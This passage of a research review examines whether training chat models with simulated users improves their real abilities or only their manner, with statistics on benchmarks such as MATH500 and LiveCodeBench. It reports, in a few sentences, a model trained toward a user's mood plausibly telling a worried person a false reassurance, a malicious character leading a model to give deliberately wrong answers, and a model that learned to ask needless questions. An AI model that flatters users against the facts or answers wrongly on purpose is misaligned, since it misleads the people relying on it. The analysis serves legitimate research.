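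observed difference = true difference × (*h* − *f*)

If the judges pass 90 percent of correct programs and 40 percent of faulty ones, a real gain of 8 points in correct code will raise the score by only 4. The score can also rise with no improvement in the code if training makes faulty programs better explained and the judges pass more of them as a result.

Lin and colleagues tested WildBench by comparing its rankings of whole models with those from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. For the top models, the correlation was between 0.95 and 0.98, depending on the scoring method. WildBench scores therefore predict which models people prefer overall, but that gives little reason to think that one group of its criteria measures numerical accuracy.

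LLM judges' bias toward long answers may also contribute to the gains. WildBench's original scoring can turn a slight win into a tie if the winning reply is much longer. The Berkeley win rate, which counts the criteria each reply meets, has no such correction. Still, length alone does not produce a high score. In Lin and colleagues' ranking of 40 models, Llama-3-70B came 5th and Llama-2-70B-chat came 33rd, though their replies had almost the same average length.

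### Neutrality and political even-handedness

The gain in neutrality is perhaps the most surprising, because the instructions for the training judges cover fit with the user's intent, usefulness and clarity but don't mention neutrality. Suh and colleagues define neutrality broadly, as staying impartial and being respectful and sensitive. One of their two examples is about giving a balanced view of a company's culture, and the other is about keeping a polite, professional tone toward a confused user. An assistant could improve on the second kind just by becoming more courteous.

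Neither example concerns politics, where neutrality is most contested and AI companies have built dedicated tests for it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) gives a working definition of political bias and a way to measure it in ChatGPT. Anthropic has reported political bias assessments for each of its models since Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025. Its "Paired Prompts" method compares a model's responses to requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives.

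Suppose one person asks for help arguing that the minimum wage should go up, and another asks for help arguing that it should not. The assistant writes the first person a persuasive essay and the second three hesitant paragraphs. Both replies are polite, and each might pass a criterion about professional tone. The bias becomes obvious only when someone compares them, which WildBench isn't built to do because it scores each reply separately against a checklist for that task.

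The results of dedicated tests also depend on the grader. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. WildBench's judges could make the same mistake and score a bland reply as neutral.

Researchers can also ask people whether they perceive a slant. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in language models' answers on contentious topics. Perceived slant may differ from what a paired test finds.

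Suh and colleagues did not give their assistants any of these tests. Commercial models' scores can't replace those results, even if their developers used simulated users, because the scores reflect every stage of training. Someone would need to test the same assistant before and after training with simulated users. Until then, "more neutral" is best taken to mean more balanced and courteous on everyday requests.

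### Why length and format matter for the split

The score for length and format adherence did not change significantly after training with simulated users. Keeping to a word limit or using the paragraph structure the user asked for is mostly a matter of presentation, so one might expect this score to rise if the training improved the assistant's manner in general.

Perhaps the assistant got better at some of these criteria and worse at others. Fuller answers make it easier to reach a 1,200-word minimum for an essay but harder to keep a tweet within 280 characters. Comments from the Berkeley user study fit this explanation. The SFTuser-trained assistant tended to lose when the request demanded brevity or a strict format, and some participants found its answers too long or too literary.

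Keeping to an exact length may also be closer to problem-solving than it looks, in which case format adherence belongs with numbers and code. Language models process text in chunks that are often several characters long, so counting characters is hard for them, especially for small models.

Either way, the results suggest a split between qualities with definite right answers and qualities that are matters of degree, rather than between manner and capability. The three flat qualities can mostly be marked right or wrong, as with a sum or a tweet's length limit. For neutrality, detail and clarity, a judge has to decide how much is enough. Training may have improved these three, or the judges may have scored fuller, more polished prose more generously where the criteria left them room. The breakdown can't distinguish these possibilities, because the same judges scored everything. Length, at least,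 would be easy to check with a short program that counts words and characters.

### How large a change could go unnoticed

"No significant change" means that the measured change was small enough to be noise. How much this tells us depends on how much noise there was. Suppose a quality has 400 criteria and an assistant meets about half of them. If the criteria are independent, the standard error of its score is

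√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400) = 2.5 percentage points

The standard error of the difference between two independent samples of this size is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5 points, which gives a 95 percent margin of error of about 7 points (1.96 × 3.5). A measured gain of 6 points would therefore count as "no significant change", even though it would be more than half of the assistant's overall gain.

With this margin, a test would detect a true gain of 5 points only about three times in ten. Detecting it four times in five would take nearly 1,600 criteria. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for comparing language models that includes a tool for this calculation. One motivation was an earlier finding that standard-size language-processing tests are too small to reliably detect many of the effects that papers report as significant.

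The 400 is an illustration, because the paper does not report how many criteria each quality has. With 400 independent criteria, a true gain equal to the overall gain of 10.4 points would be statistically significant about five times in six, so three flat qualities would be fairly good evidence that those qualities improved less than average. With 100 criteria, the same gain would be significant less than one time in three, and a flat result would be very weak evidence of that. Suh and colleagues have released their code and trained assistants, so other researchers could redo the sorting and count the criteria.

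The calculation above treats the two assistants' scores as independent, but both assistants answered the same tasks. If they tend to pass and fail the same criteria, some of the noise cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for this:

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

Here SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 3.5 to 2.5 points and the margin from 7 to about 5.

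Clustering works in the opposite direction. One bad reply can fail several criteria at once, so 400 criteria contain less information than 400 separate tasks would. In one reading-comprehension test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. If all 11,667 criteria in the Berkeley results were independent, the standard error of an overall satisfaction rate would be a little under half a point. The main results table lists standard errors of about one point for these rates, according to its caption. Clustering therefore seems to double the standard error, and the 95 percent margins are about two points.

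In the example with 400 criteria, suppose each task contributes four criteria, and the differences between the assistants on criteria from the same task have a correlation of 0.3. The margin then grows by a factor of √(1 + 3 × 0.3), or about 1.4, from 5 points back to almost 7. So the effects of pairing and clustering on the margin might roughly cancel out. Clustering could matter more for numerical accuracy, because its criteria probably come from relatively few tasks.

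Some of the noise comes from the assistant itself, which may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this noise from the noise due to the choice of questions. Researchers can reduce the assistant's noise by having it answer every task several times. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly, collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the score. Generating the extra answers would be cheap with a 3B assistant, though judging them would cost more.

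The judges also add noise, because results can depend on which judge model the researchers choose and how they phrase its instructions. Ordinary standard errors don't account for either. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than corrected ones in two applications, on safety and ideology. The problem is probably milder in the Berkeley study, because three judges vote and some of their errors affect both assistants equally. But it is another reason not to read much into a small difference.

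The split is a claim that one gain is larger than the other, so even a reliable gain in clarity and a reliable null result for numbers would not quite establish it. Suppose clarity rose by 12 points with a margin of error of 4, and numerical accuracy by 5 points with a margin of 7. Only the first gain is significant, but the difference between them is 7 points, with a margin of about 8 if the two estimates are independent. The data would therefore not show that clarity improved more. Suh and colleagues report no direct comparison of this kind.

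To show that training leaves numerical accuracy alone, a researcher would need an equivalence test, which means deciding how small a change is too small to matter and then showing that the plausible range for the true change lies entirely within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such tests with limits fixed in advance, and handles clustering by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. With a limit of 3 points either way and a correlation of 0.5 between the two assistants, a researcher would need about 2,400 independent criteria, a fifth of all those in WildBench, for an 80 percent chance of confirming that any change was within that limit. Mathematics tests with an answer key can supply that many questions much more easily, and they don't need a judge to guess whether an answer is right.

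## Mathematics and coding tests before and after training

Several teams have trained models on simulated conversations to improve how they engage with people, and given them the same automatically scored tests, mostly in mathematics and programming, before and after. These models learned to comfort or tutor people, which is more specialized than the general chat in the Berkeley study, so their results are only indirect evidence about general chat.

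### An assistant rewarded for a simulated user's mood

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues at Tencent (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, to give emotional support. The simulated user runs on DeepSeek-V3 and has a persona, a background story, a goal and a hidden intention. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, for example, the user believes they did nothing wrong and wants the other person to agree.

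After each reply, the simulator works out how the persona would feel, adjusts an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the next message in that mood. The conversation ends when the persona's emotional goal is met, when the score falls to zero, or after 10 turns. The conversation's reward is the final score divided by 100. Wang and colleagues call this reward "verifiable" because the simulator derives each change through set reasoning steps. But unlike the answer to a sum, the reward can't be checked against an outside fact.

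They trained four versions of the model. Two used GRPO, the algorithm from the Berkeley study, and two used PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. With each algorithm, one version replied directly and the other wrote out private reasoning first.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Sentient Benchmark | Chit-chat | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 13.3 | 37.8 | 77.8 | 26.7 | 70.4 |
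| PPO, direct reply | 61.7 | 53.4 | 76.2 | 33.3 | 72.3 |
| PPO, reasoning first | 79.2 | 62.1 | 76.6 | 28.0 | 68.6 |
| GRPO, direct reply | 68.3 | 49.2 | 77.4 | 30.0 | 72.1 |
| GRPO, reasoning first | 72.0 | 53.0 | 75.2 | 29.3 | 69.7 |

The Sentient Benchmark consists of emotional-support conversations with the same kind of simulated user. MATH500 contains 500 mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming contests. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as writing more than 400 words.

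None of the scores for mathematics or following instructions changed by more than 3 points after training, while the best version gained 66 points on the Sentient Benchmark. The share of its conversations that ended with an emotion score below 10 fell from 76 percent to 9 percent. The original model mostly offered structured solutions, and all four trained versions had a much more empathetic style.

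But DeepSeek-V3 supplied both the reward and the main test, so some of the 66 points may come from learning what DeepSeek-V3 in particular rates as comforting. Wang and colleagues added the chit-chat setting to see whether the gains extended to everyday conversation. The best version gained 24 points there, which is still a lot. However, the setting extends the same simulation framework, so it isn't an independent check.

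They also trained models with a more demanding simulated user, who revealed less and accepted fewer of the model's attempts at support. The PPO version with reasoning scored 66.4 on the Sentient Benchmark, down from 79.2 with the original user, and the direct-reply version scored 19.8, down from 61.7. Both also did worse than the versions trained with the original user when tested with the demanding one. A weak model has very little to learn from a user who is almost impossible to please, so the advantage of realistic users in the Berkeley study probably doesn't come from difficulty alone.

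### How much of the change is noise

On MATH500, the standard error of the original model's score is

√(0.778 × 0.222 ÷ 500) = 1.9 percentage points

The best version's score fell from 77.8 to 76.6, a difference of six problems. If the results before and after training have a correlation of 0.5, the 95 percent margin of error for the change is about 3.7 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 2 or 3. This comparison could easily miss a small loss, but not one of 10 points.

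All four trained versions scored lower than the original model on MATH500 and higher on LiveCodeBench. This agreement may be due to chance, because all four are compared with the same original scores. If the original model happened to score a little high on MATH500 and a little low on LiveCodeBench, every trained version will seem to have changed in the same direction on each test.

The noise in the LiveCodeBench scores depends on how many problems Wang and colleagues used. They say only that they used "release_v6", which has 1,055 problems according to systems-analysis.ru. But they probably used 150, because all five scores match whole numbers of problems out of 150 (40, 50, 42, 45 and 44, in the order of the table). A random score with one decimal place would match only about 15 percent of the time, so five matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

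With 150 problems, the standard error is 3.6 points, and the rise from 26.7 to 33.3 means ten more solved problems. The margin of error for that change is about 7 points if the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, and about 10 if they are independent. The rise is also the largest of four changes, and the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If the researchers did use all 1,055 problems, the rise would be well outside the margin of error.

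### The same training with other judges and larger models

A team from SenseTime and several Chinese universities later retested RLVER with three newer models as judges (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*). RLVER scored 33 to 46 points higher than the original model on the Sentient Benchmark, depending on the judge. On EQBench3, a separate test of emotional intelligence that uses role-play and transcript analysis, the difference ranged from −0.1 to 1.7 points.

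This makes RLVER's mathematics scores harder to interpret. If the training barely affected a different test of emotional skill, it's no surprise that it barely affected mathematics. RLVER may have taught the model to do well in one kind of conversation and changed little else. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against this narrow reading. On real counseling dialogues, RLVER scored 2.96 out of 5 for overall quality, against 2.34 for the original model.

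Huang and colleagues' method, CARE, is better evidence for a split between how an assistant engages with people and what it can do, because its gains carry over to EQBench3. CARE keeps RLVER's simulated conversations but replaces the emotion score. At each turn, one model writes criteria suited to that moment, for instance giving more weight to comfort early on and more to understanding the problem later. A second model scores the reply against them. When 15 annotators with psychology-related backgrounds chose between replies from CARE, RLVER and a third method, they picked CARE's 51.5 percent of the time.

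| Model, before → after CARE | EQBench3 | LiveCodeBench | MATH-500 | IFBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.5 → 55.9 | 49.1 → 51.4 | 73.6 → 73.6 | 23.5 → 26.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.6 → 68.2 | 62.7 → 70.6 | 85.0 → 85.8 | 21.9 → 20.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 68.9 → 74.0 | 77.4 → 83.0 | 88.6 → 89.6 | 21.3 → 20.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.5 → 76.4 | 78.1 → 85.5 | 92.0 → 90.4 | 21.9 → 23.1 |

(IFBench, like IFEval, tests instructions that a program can check. The EQBench3 scores come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge.)

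Mathematics scores were flat on average, changing by 0.05 points across the four models, while coding scores rose in all four, by an average of 5.8 points. The unrounded LiveCodeBench scores all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 442, which is almost certainly the size of the test. If so, the three Qwen3 models solved 35, 25 and 33 more problems after training, and each gain exceeds the 95 percent margin even if the scores before and after are treated as independent. The 7B model solved ten more, which could be due to chance.

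Huang and colleagues treat these results as a sign that general abilities survive the training, but they don't explain why coding improved. Practice in comforting people seems unlikely to have made the models better at algorithms. Perhaps the trained models finish more of their answers within the length limit, or more often put their code where the scoring program expects it. Counting the answers that are unfinished or that the scoring program can't read, before and after training, would test this. It would also help to compare against a model trained with the same algorithm for the same number of steps on an unrelated reward. Until someone runs these checks, the result is an exception to the idea that such training leaves coding scores alone, though probably not evidence of better problem-solving.

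Bo and colleagues tested their own method, NeMo, in much the same way. NeMo trains Qwen2.5-7B with a simulated user that tracks two needs, emotional relief and help thinking through a problem. It rewards each reply according to how much the simulated user improves when the conversation is continued briefly. The average of the two user scores rose from 58.9 to 79.1, and from 51.6 to 73.4 with users whose needs shifted differently from those in training. The trained model stayed close to the original on most tasks across two mathematics tests, a commonsense reading test and a general-knowledge test. The paper presents these test results only as a chart, so a loss of a few points is hard to rule out.

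### Tutors that learn to hold back the answer

Tutoring is a more demanding case, because a good tutor has to avoid doing what mathematics tests reward. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to tutor a simulated student, played by Llama-3.1-8B. The two discuss a problem for up to 16 turns, and then the student attempts it several times. LLM judges check whether the tutor gave away the solution and whether it was helpful. The basic reward is

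reward = share of the student's attempts that are correct − λ (if any judge rejects the conversation)

The penalty λ sets how much good teaching matters relative to right answers. With λ at zero, the tutor raised the student's success rate by 36.2 percentage points, but it gave away the solution in 89.5 percent of conversations. With λ at 0.75, it raised the success rate by 25.3 points and gave away the solution in 10.6 percent. The researchers ran standard tests on the tutor trained with a stricter version of the reward, which does not count the student's success whenever a judge rejects the conversation.

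| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Student's improvement (points) | Solution given away (%) | GSM8K | MATH500 | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3 | 86.8 | 75.4 | 77.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, strict reward | 12.6 | 5.3 | 86.1 | 73.6 | 77.3 |
| Same, with private reasoning | 20.5 | 6.9 | 85.3 | 76.8 | 77.1 |
| Preference optimization | 16.4 | 35.6 | 87.0 | 76.4 | 78.0 |
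| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.9 | 36.0 | 79.5 | 66.0 | 79.3 |

(GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, and MMLU of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.)

Reinforcement learning made the tutor much less likely to give away the solution and changed its test scores by less than 2 points. Supervised fine-tuning on conversations that the judges had accepted lowered its MATH500 score by 9.4 points, well beyond the noise, and did not improve its tutoring. This is probably the study's most useful comparison on side effects. Both methods used conversations from the same simulated set-up, so whether practice with simulated users harms mathematics seems to depend heavily on the training method.

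Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues conclude that their reinforcement learning preserves the ability to solve problems, but their results on MathTutorBench, a separate test for tutors, show some loss. The original model solved 87 percent of the problems, while the tutors trained with λ at 0, 0.75 and 1.25 solved 86, 79 and 83 percent, respectively. The tutor at 0.75, which lost 8 points, had one of the best balances between helping the student and holding back the answer, and the researchers didn't report its GSM8K or MATH500 scores.

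The loss doesn't grow steadily with the penalty, so some of it may be noise. Some may also occur because a tutor that has learned to respond to a problem with a hint will fail a test that expects a number, even if it could have produced the number. Distinguishing these failures from inability requires reading the failed answers, not just the accuracy score.

### Character training

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) changed the personality of three small chat models without any simulated person. It first used preference optimization to make each model answer the way a larger model does when it plays a given character, such as a loving or a sarcastic one. Each model then wrote 10,000 reflections on itself and 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which it played both sides, all in character, and was trained on these texts with supervised fine-tuning. Nobody in these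 conversations has a problem to solve, so the study is at best loosely related to training with simulated users.

It also included no mathematics or programming test. The researchers tested three of their 11 characters on five multiple-choice tests. They counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so the models didn't have to write one out. They report that only a deliberately malicious character notably lowered scores.

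Training left scores roughly unchanged for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, but not for Qwen 2.5 7B. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, Qwen's score fell from 54.7 to 47.4 with the loving character and to 47.9 with the one devoted to the flourishing of humanity. The standard errors are 1.2 points, so these drops of about 7 points are very unlikely to be chance. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, Qwen gained 8 to 11 points with all three characters, including the malicious one. Three such different characters seem unlikely to all improve common sense, so the training may instead have changed how the model handles the test's format.

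A test score can also fall without any loss of knowledge. Llama's score on a set of science questions fell from 59.2 to 41.9 with the malicious character, whose written principles encourage plausible but misleading advice. Maiya and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to give wrong answers.

### What a stable score leaves open

For models trained with reinforcement learning on simulated users, the standard tests are fairly good evidence that mathematical ability did not collapse. No MATH-500 score fell by more than 2.6 points in RLVER, CARE or the strict tutor. The tests are weaker evidence against a small loss, for the same reasons that the flat results on the Berkeley checklist are weak evidence of no change. They also leave a strong model little room to show a gain. Qwen3-32B scored 92 percent on MATH-500 before any empathy training. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) lists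 a top score of 90.5 percent, and the company no longer runs the test on new models because scores are no longer rising much.

A bigger limitation is that a standard test puts one complete question in one message, and nobody reacts to the answer. RLVER's training conversations instead start from an instruction to make a friend feel better, and the simulated user's mood determines the reward. If this training affects accuracy, the effect is most likely to appear in similar conversations.

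Suppose someone writes that they are ashamed of their $2,400 credit card debt, can spare $180 a month, and really need to hear it will be gone within a year. Twelve payments come to $2,160, which wouldn't clear the debt even without interest. A model trained to improve the user's mood might do this multiplication correctly in a test but still tell the worried person yes. This is plausible because other experiments have found that training for warmth can lower accuracy. Researchers could test for it by placing MATH500-style problems in the middle of emotional conversations and comparing the same model's accuracy there before and after training.

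Standard tests can also miss improvements. An assistant that learned to ask for missing details, as the dinner-bill example required, would score no higher on MATH500, because the problems there include all the necessary details.

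## Tasks in which the user leaves out information

Several teams have trained models to get the kind of detail that the dinner-bill assistant missed, usually with a reward based on a check of the result. Their studies are the strongest evidence that how an assistant engages with people can't be neatly separated from what it can do.

### What models lose when a problem arrives in pieces

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much worse models do when the user doesn't state the whole problem at once. They took 600 tasks from standard tests, including math word problems, short programs and database queries, and split each into pieces that together contain the same information. In one problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs, makes 20 an hour and loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting. In the split version, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready for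 the snowball fight, then reveals at most one more piece per message. GPT-4o-mini played the user and picked the piece that best fit the conversation.

The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each task in each format, more than 200,000 conversations in total. On the math problems, the models averaged 87 percent when one message contained the whole problem and 60 percent when it was split across several messages. They averaged 86 percent when a single message listed all the pieces, so the rewording did not cause the drop. Across all six kinds of task, the models lost an average of 39 percent of their original score. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the strongest models at the time, lost about the same share as Llama-3.1-8B.

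The simulated user keeps revealing pieces until the model gets the answer right or no pieces are left, so a model that failed had received all the information by the end. One common problem was answering too early. For example, if the user says that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, a model may answer that he needs three hours. The user then mentions melting, which cuts the rate to 12 an hour and makes the answer five hours, but the model may keep parts of its earlier answer instead of starting again.

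The models also became much less consistent. For each task, Laban and Hayashi compared the 90th and 10th percentiles of a model's scores, which represent its best and worst conversations. The best-case score fell by only 16 percent in the split format, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points. If a model solves a problem in one conversation and fails in the next, it probably hasn't lost the ability to solve it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, likewise attribute the drop to a breakdown in the interaction rather than a lack of capability.

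A similar gap appears with real people. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) gave participants multiple-choice questions to answer with a chatbot's help. They turned off copy and paste, so participants had to type the question to the chatbot themselves.

| Correct answers (%) | GPT-4o alone | People using GPT-4o | People alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elementary math | 99 | 92 | 78 |
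| High school math | 85 | 70 | 41 |
| College math | 73 | 52 | 28 |
| Conceptual physics | 97 | 84 | 55 |
| Moral scenarios | 72 | 79 | 73 |

Except on the moral scenarios, people using GPT-4o did significantly worse than GPT-4o did alone. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though GPT-4o had answered the question correctly on its own in all 50 attempts. GPT-4o gave the participant the right answer in only 36 percent of these conversations. It gave no clear answer in another 43 percent and a wrong answer in the rest. Most of these participants had not typed the question more or less as written, and often they asked a related question that left out something critical.

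The gap also affects comparisons between models. When the models worked alone, GPT-4o beat the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B by an average of 25 points. People using GPT-4o beat people using Llama by only 9, partly because people sometimes caught Llama's mistakes.

Newer models still solve fewer problems when they can't get the missing details. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) replaces the full descriptions of 500 real software problems with vague opening messages. A simulated user who knows the full description answers the agent's questions, and the agent succeeds only if its code passes the problem's tests. On a sample of 50 problems, making the user unavailable after the opening message cut the success rate from 68 to 40 percent with GPT-5-mini and from 58 to 44 percent with GPT-5.

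King and Flanigan also improved the results without training. With a standard coding agent, GPT-5-mini solved 34.3 percent of the 500 problems. It solved 58.8 percent when they instructed it to list the details it needed, mark the unknown ones and ask about them. GPT-5's rate rose from 47.5 to 58.0 percent. GPT-5 is better than GPT-5-mini at the harder engineering problems, but it did worse on simple ones, partly because it asked too many questions. In one conversation, the user answered only two questions from a long list. GPT-5 didn't repeat an important unanswered question and wrote the wrong fix.

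These models date from 2025, and the gap may be closing for some newer ones. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) describes tests of models that look up documents before answering. Spreading a question over several messages still generally made them less accurate, but at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance. Such a model has little to gain from training in this skill.

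### How success can rise without better problem-solving

Suppose a model solves 60 percent of problems when it has all the details, and always fails when one is missing. If it obtains the missing detail in 30 percent of conversations, its success rate is

0.30 × 0.60 = 18 percent

Suppose training then teaches it to ask better questions, so that it obtains the detail in 70 percent of conversations. Its success rate becomes

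0.70 × 0.60 = 42 percent

The success rate more than doubles even though the model is no better at solving problems. Better problem-solving alone could not have achieved this, because a model that solved every complete problem but still obtained the missing detail only 30 percent of the time would succeed in 30 percent of conversations.

The calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to obtain the missing detail for easy and hard problems, and that it never guesses it correctly. But a higher success rate could also come from better guesses about what the user left out, or better use of details that arrive late. It could also come from better problem-solving, which training on hundreds of programming tasks might well produce.

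To find out, researchers can give the model fully stated versions of the same problems before and after training. In the example, its score on them would stay at 60 percent. If the score rose to 75 percent, some of the improvement in conversation would come from greater capability.

### A reward based on where the conversation leads

To give clarifying questions credit for what they lead to, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, rewarded each reply according to the conversations that might follow it:

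reward for a reply = expected value of the whole conversation, given that reply

value of a conversation = correctness − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

*Correctness* compares the final solution with a reference, for example by running the code or checking the answer to a math problem. The middle term penalizes length, measured in tokens, the chunks of text that language models process. For code and mathematics λ is 0.0005, so the penalty reaches its maximum of 1 at 2,000 tokens. *Interactivity* is an LLM judge's score from 0 to 1 for how engaging the assistant is and how well it works out what the user needs. The researchers estimate the expected value by simulating three continuations of up to two turns each, with GPT-4o-mini as the user, and averaging the results.

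In the dinner-bill example, suppose the assistant immediately answers $43.20. The user notices the problem in one of the three continuations, so correctness averages 0.33. With 600 tokens and an interactivity score of 0.3, the reward is 0.33 − 0.30 + 0.3 = 0.33. If the assistant instead asks whether everyone is paying, it might reach the right answer in all three continuations, with 400 tokens and an interactivity score of 0.8. The reward is then 1 − 0.20 + 0.8 = 1.6. If the reward measured only whether the immediate reply was correct, it would be zero in both cases.

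A higher reward under this formula doesn't guarantee more correct results, because a lively conversation that ends in a wrong answer can get the same reward as a dull one that ends in a right answer.

Wu and colleagues trained four versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They had GPT-4o generate the assistant's side of 500 training conversations for each kind of task, and used the reward to choose among its replies. One version learned from these conversations by supervised fine-tuning and another by preference optimization (called offline in the table). The other two versions started from these two and then practiced with the simulated user themselves.

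| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Code: pass rate (%) | Code: interactivity | Math: accuracy (%) | Math: interactivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 9.3 | 22.0 | 11.0 | 44.0 |
| Instructed to ask questions, no training | 11.0 | 33.7 | 12.5 | 46.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11.7 | 42.0 | 13.5 | 58.0 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 14.0 | 40.7 | 13.0 | 52.0 |
| Preference optimization, offline | 12.3 | 46.7 | 15.5 | 50.0 |
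| Preference optimization, with further practice | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.5 | 60.0 |

(Interactivity is on a scale from 0 to 100.)

All four trained versions got more correct results than the original model, which is evidence against the idea that training improves only how an assistant engages with people. Still, manner changed far more than correctness. On the coding tasks, the last version gained 30 points for interactivity and less than 4 points in pass rate. In math, it answered 33 of 200 problems correctly, up from 22. This gain of 5.5 points is borderline, because the margin of error is about 5 points if the results before and after training have a correlation of 0.5, and about 7 if they are independent. Instructing the original model to ask questions produced 1.5 of those points.

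It's also unclear where the extra correct answers come from. The training conversations contain work on math and coding problems by GPT-4o, a much stronger model than Llama, so Llama may have learned some problem-solving from it along with the habit of asking questions. The main results cover only conversations and don't include tests with the same problems fully stated. GPT-4o-mini played the user in both training and testing, so some of the gain may not carry over to other users, as happened with the role-playing simulators in the Berkeley study.

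Wu and colleagues compared different rewards only on a third task, editing documents, which limits what the comparison can show. Rewarding replies by looking ahead in the conversation produced documents closer to the target, shorter conversations and more interactivity than rewarding the immediate reply, even when the immediate reward also combined correctness, length and interactivity. But they didn't test a look-ahead reward without correctness, which would have shown whether checking the result is necessary or whether rewarding interactivity alone would also produce more correct answers.

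The training also made the model ask questions when it didn't need to. Wu and colleagues tested the version trained on coding tasks with clear and ambiguous questions about short texts. It asked for clarification on 52.8 percent of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3 percent for the original model. It answered 72.3 percent of the clear questions directly, down from 90.4 percent. If asking needlessly and failing to ask when necessary are equally bad, the training helps overall only when more than about a third of questions are ambiguous.

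### Learning which questions are worth asking

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, started from the economic idea of the *value of information*. A question is worth asking to the extent that the answer lets the assistant do better:

value of a question = expected quality of the best result after the answer − expected quality of the best result without it

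In one of their examples, someone wants a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask about the food or about the wood of the table. If the picture is for a furniture catalog, the question about the table is probably more useful.

The researchers applied this to writing descriptions for an image generator. They started with very detailed descriptions of photographs, had a language model break each one into details, and hid 1 to 15 of them. Another model call turned the remaining details into a natural-sounding request. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, reads the request, asks questions and writes a final description. A simulated user who knows the full description answers only what the assistant asks. The reward is the share of hidden details that a judge model finds in the final description.

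This reward could also teach the assistant to guess better, for instance by adding a blue sky to every outdoor scene. The training method, a version of GRPO, somewhat discourages this because it compares 32 conversations about the same request. A detail that is easy to guess tends to appear in most of the descriptions, so including it gives a conversation little advantage over the others.

Pranav M R and colleagues then used 78 new requests to test directly whether training made the assistant better at guessing hidden details. When the assistant could ask as many questions as there were hidden details, and the user answered them all, training raised the share it recovered from 27.7 to 78.2 percent. When no questions were allowed, the untrained assistant recovered 14.8 percent and the trained one 13.6 percent. The 95 percent interval for that difference runs from a loss of 3.5 points to a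 gain of 1.2, so nearly all of the improvement depends on asking questions.

The trained assistant's questions were also longer, by 22 to 37 words on average, and so were the answers. It may have asked for more in each question, so comparing assistants after an equal number of questions may slightly favour it. In tests where the assistant decided when to stop, its advantage was 45 to 58 points. This fell to 6 to 17 points after the researchers adjusted for the number of questions and the lengths of the questions, answers and final descriptions. That adjustment is probably too strict, because a good question often draws out more information, which makes the answer longer.

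The trained assistant still had trouble deciding when to stop asking questions. It usually stopped before it had asked one question per hidden detail, and it recovered 7 to 13 points less than when it had to keep asking. Training with a simulated user who might lose patience did not help, even in tests with impatient simulated users.

The researchers also ran a preregistered study with 76 people. Each participant completed six rounds, three with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one, for a total of 456 rounds. In each round, the participant looked at a picture, wrote a request for an image that would match it, and answered up to 15 questions, though they could stop at any point. The assistant then wrote the description for the image generator.

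| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions the person answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time (seconds) | 534 | 440 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the description's similarity to the reference description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the target picture | 0.009 | 0.016 |

People using the trained assistant got images that matched the target better and finished about a minute and a half sooner. They answered fewer questions but read and wrote 72 more words per round, so the task may not have felt easier. The size of the improvement is also hard to interpret, because the similarity scores come from an embedding model and a higher score doesn't guarantee that a person would like the image more.

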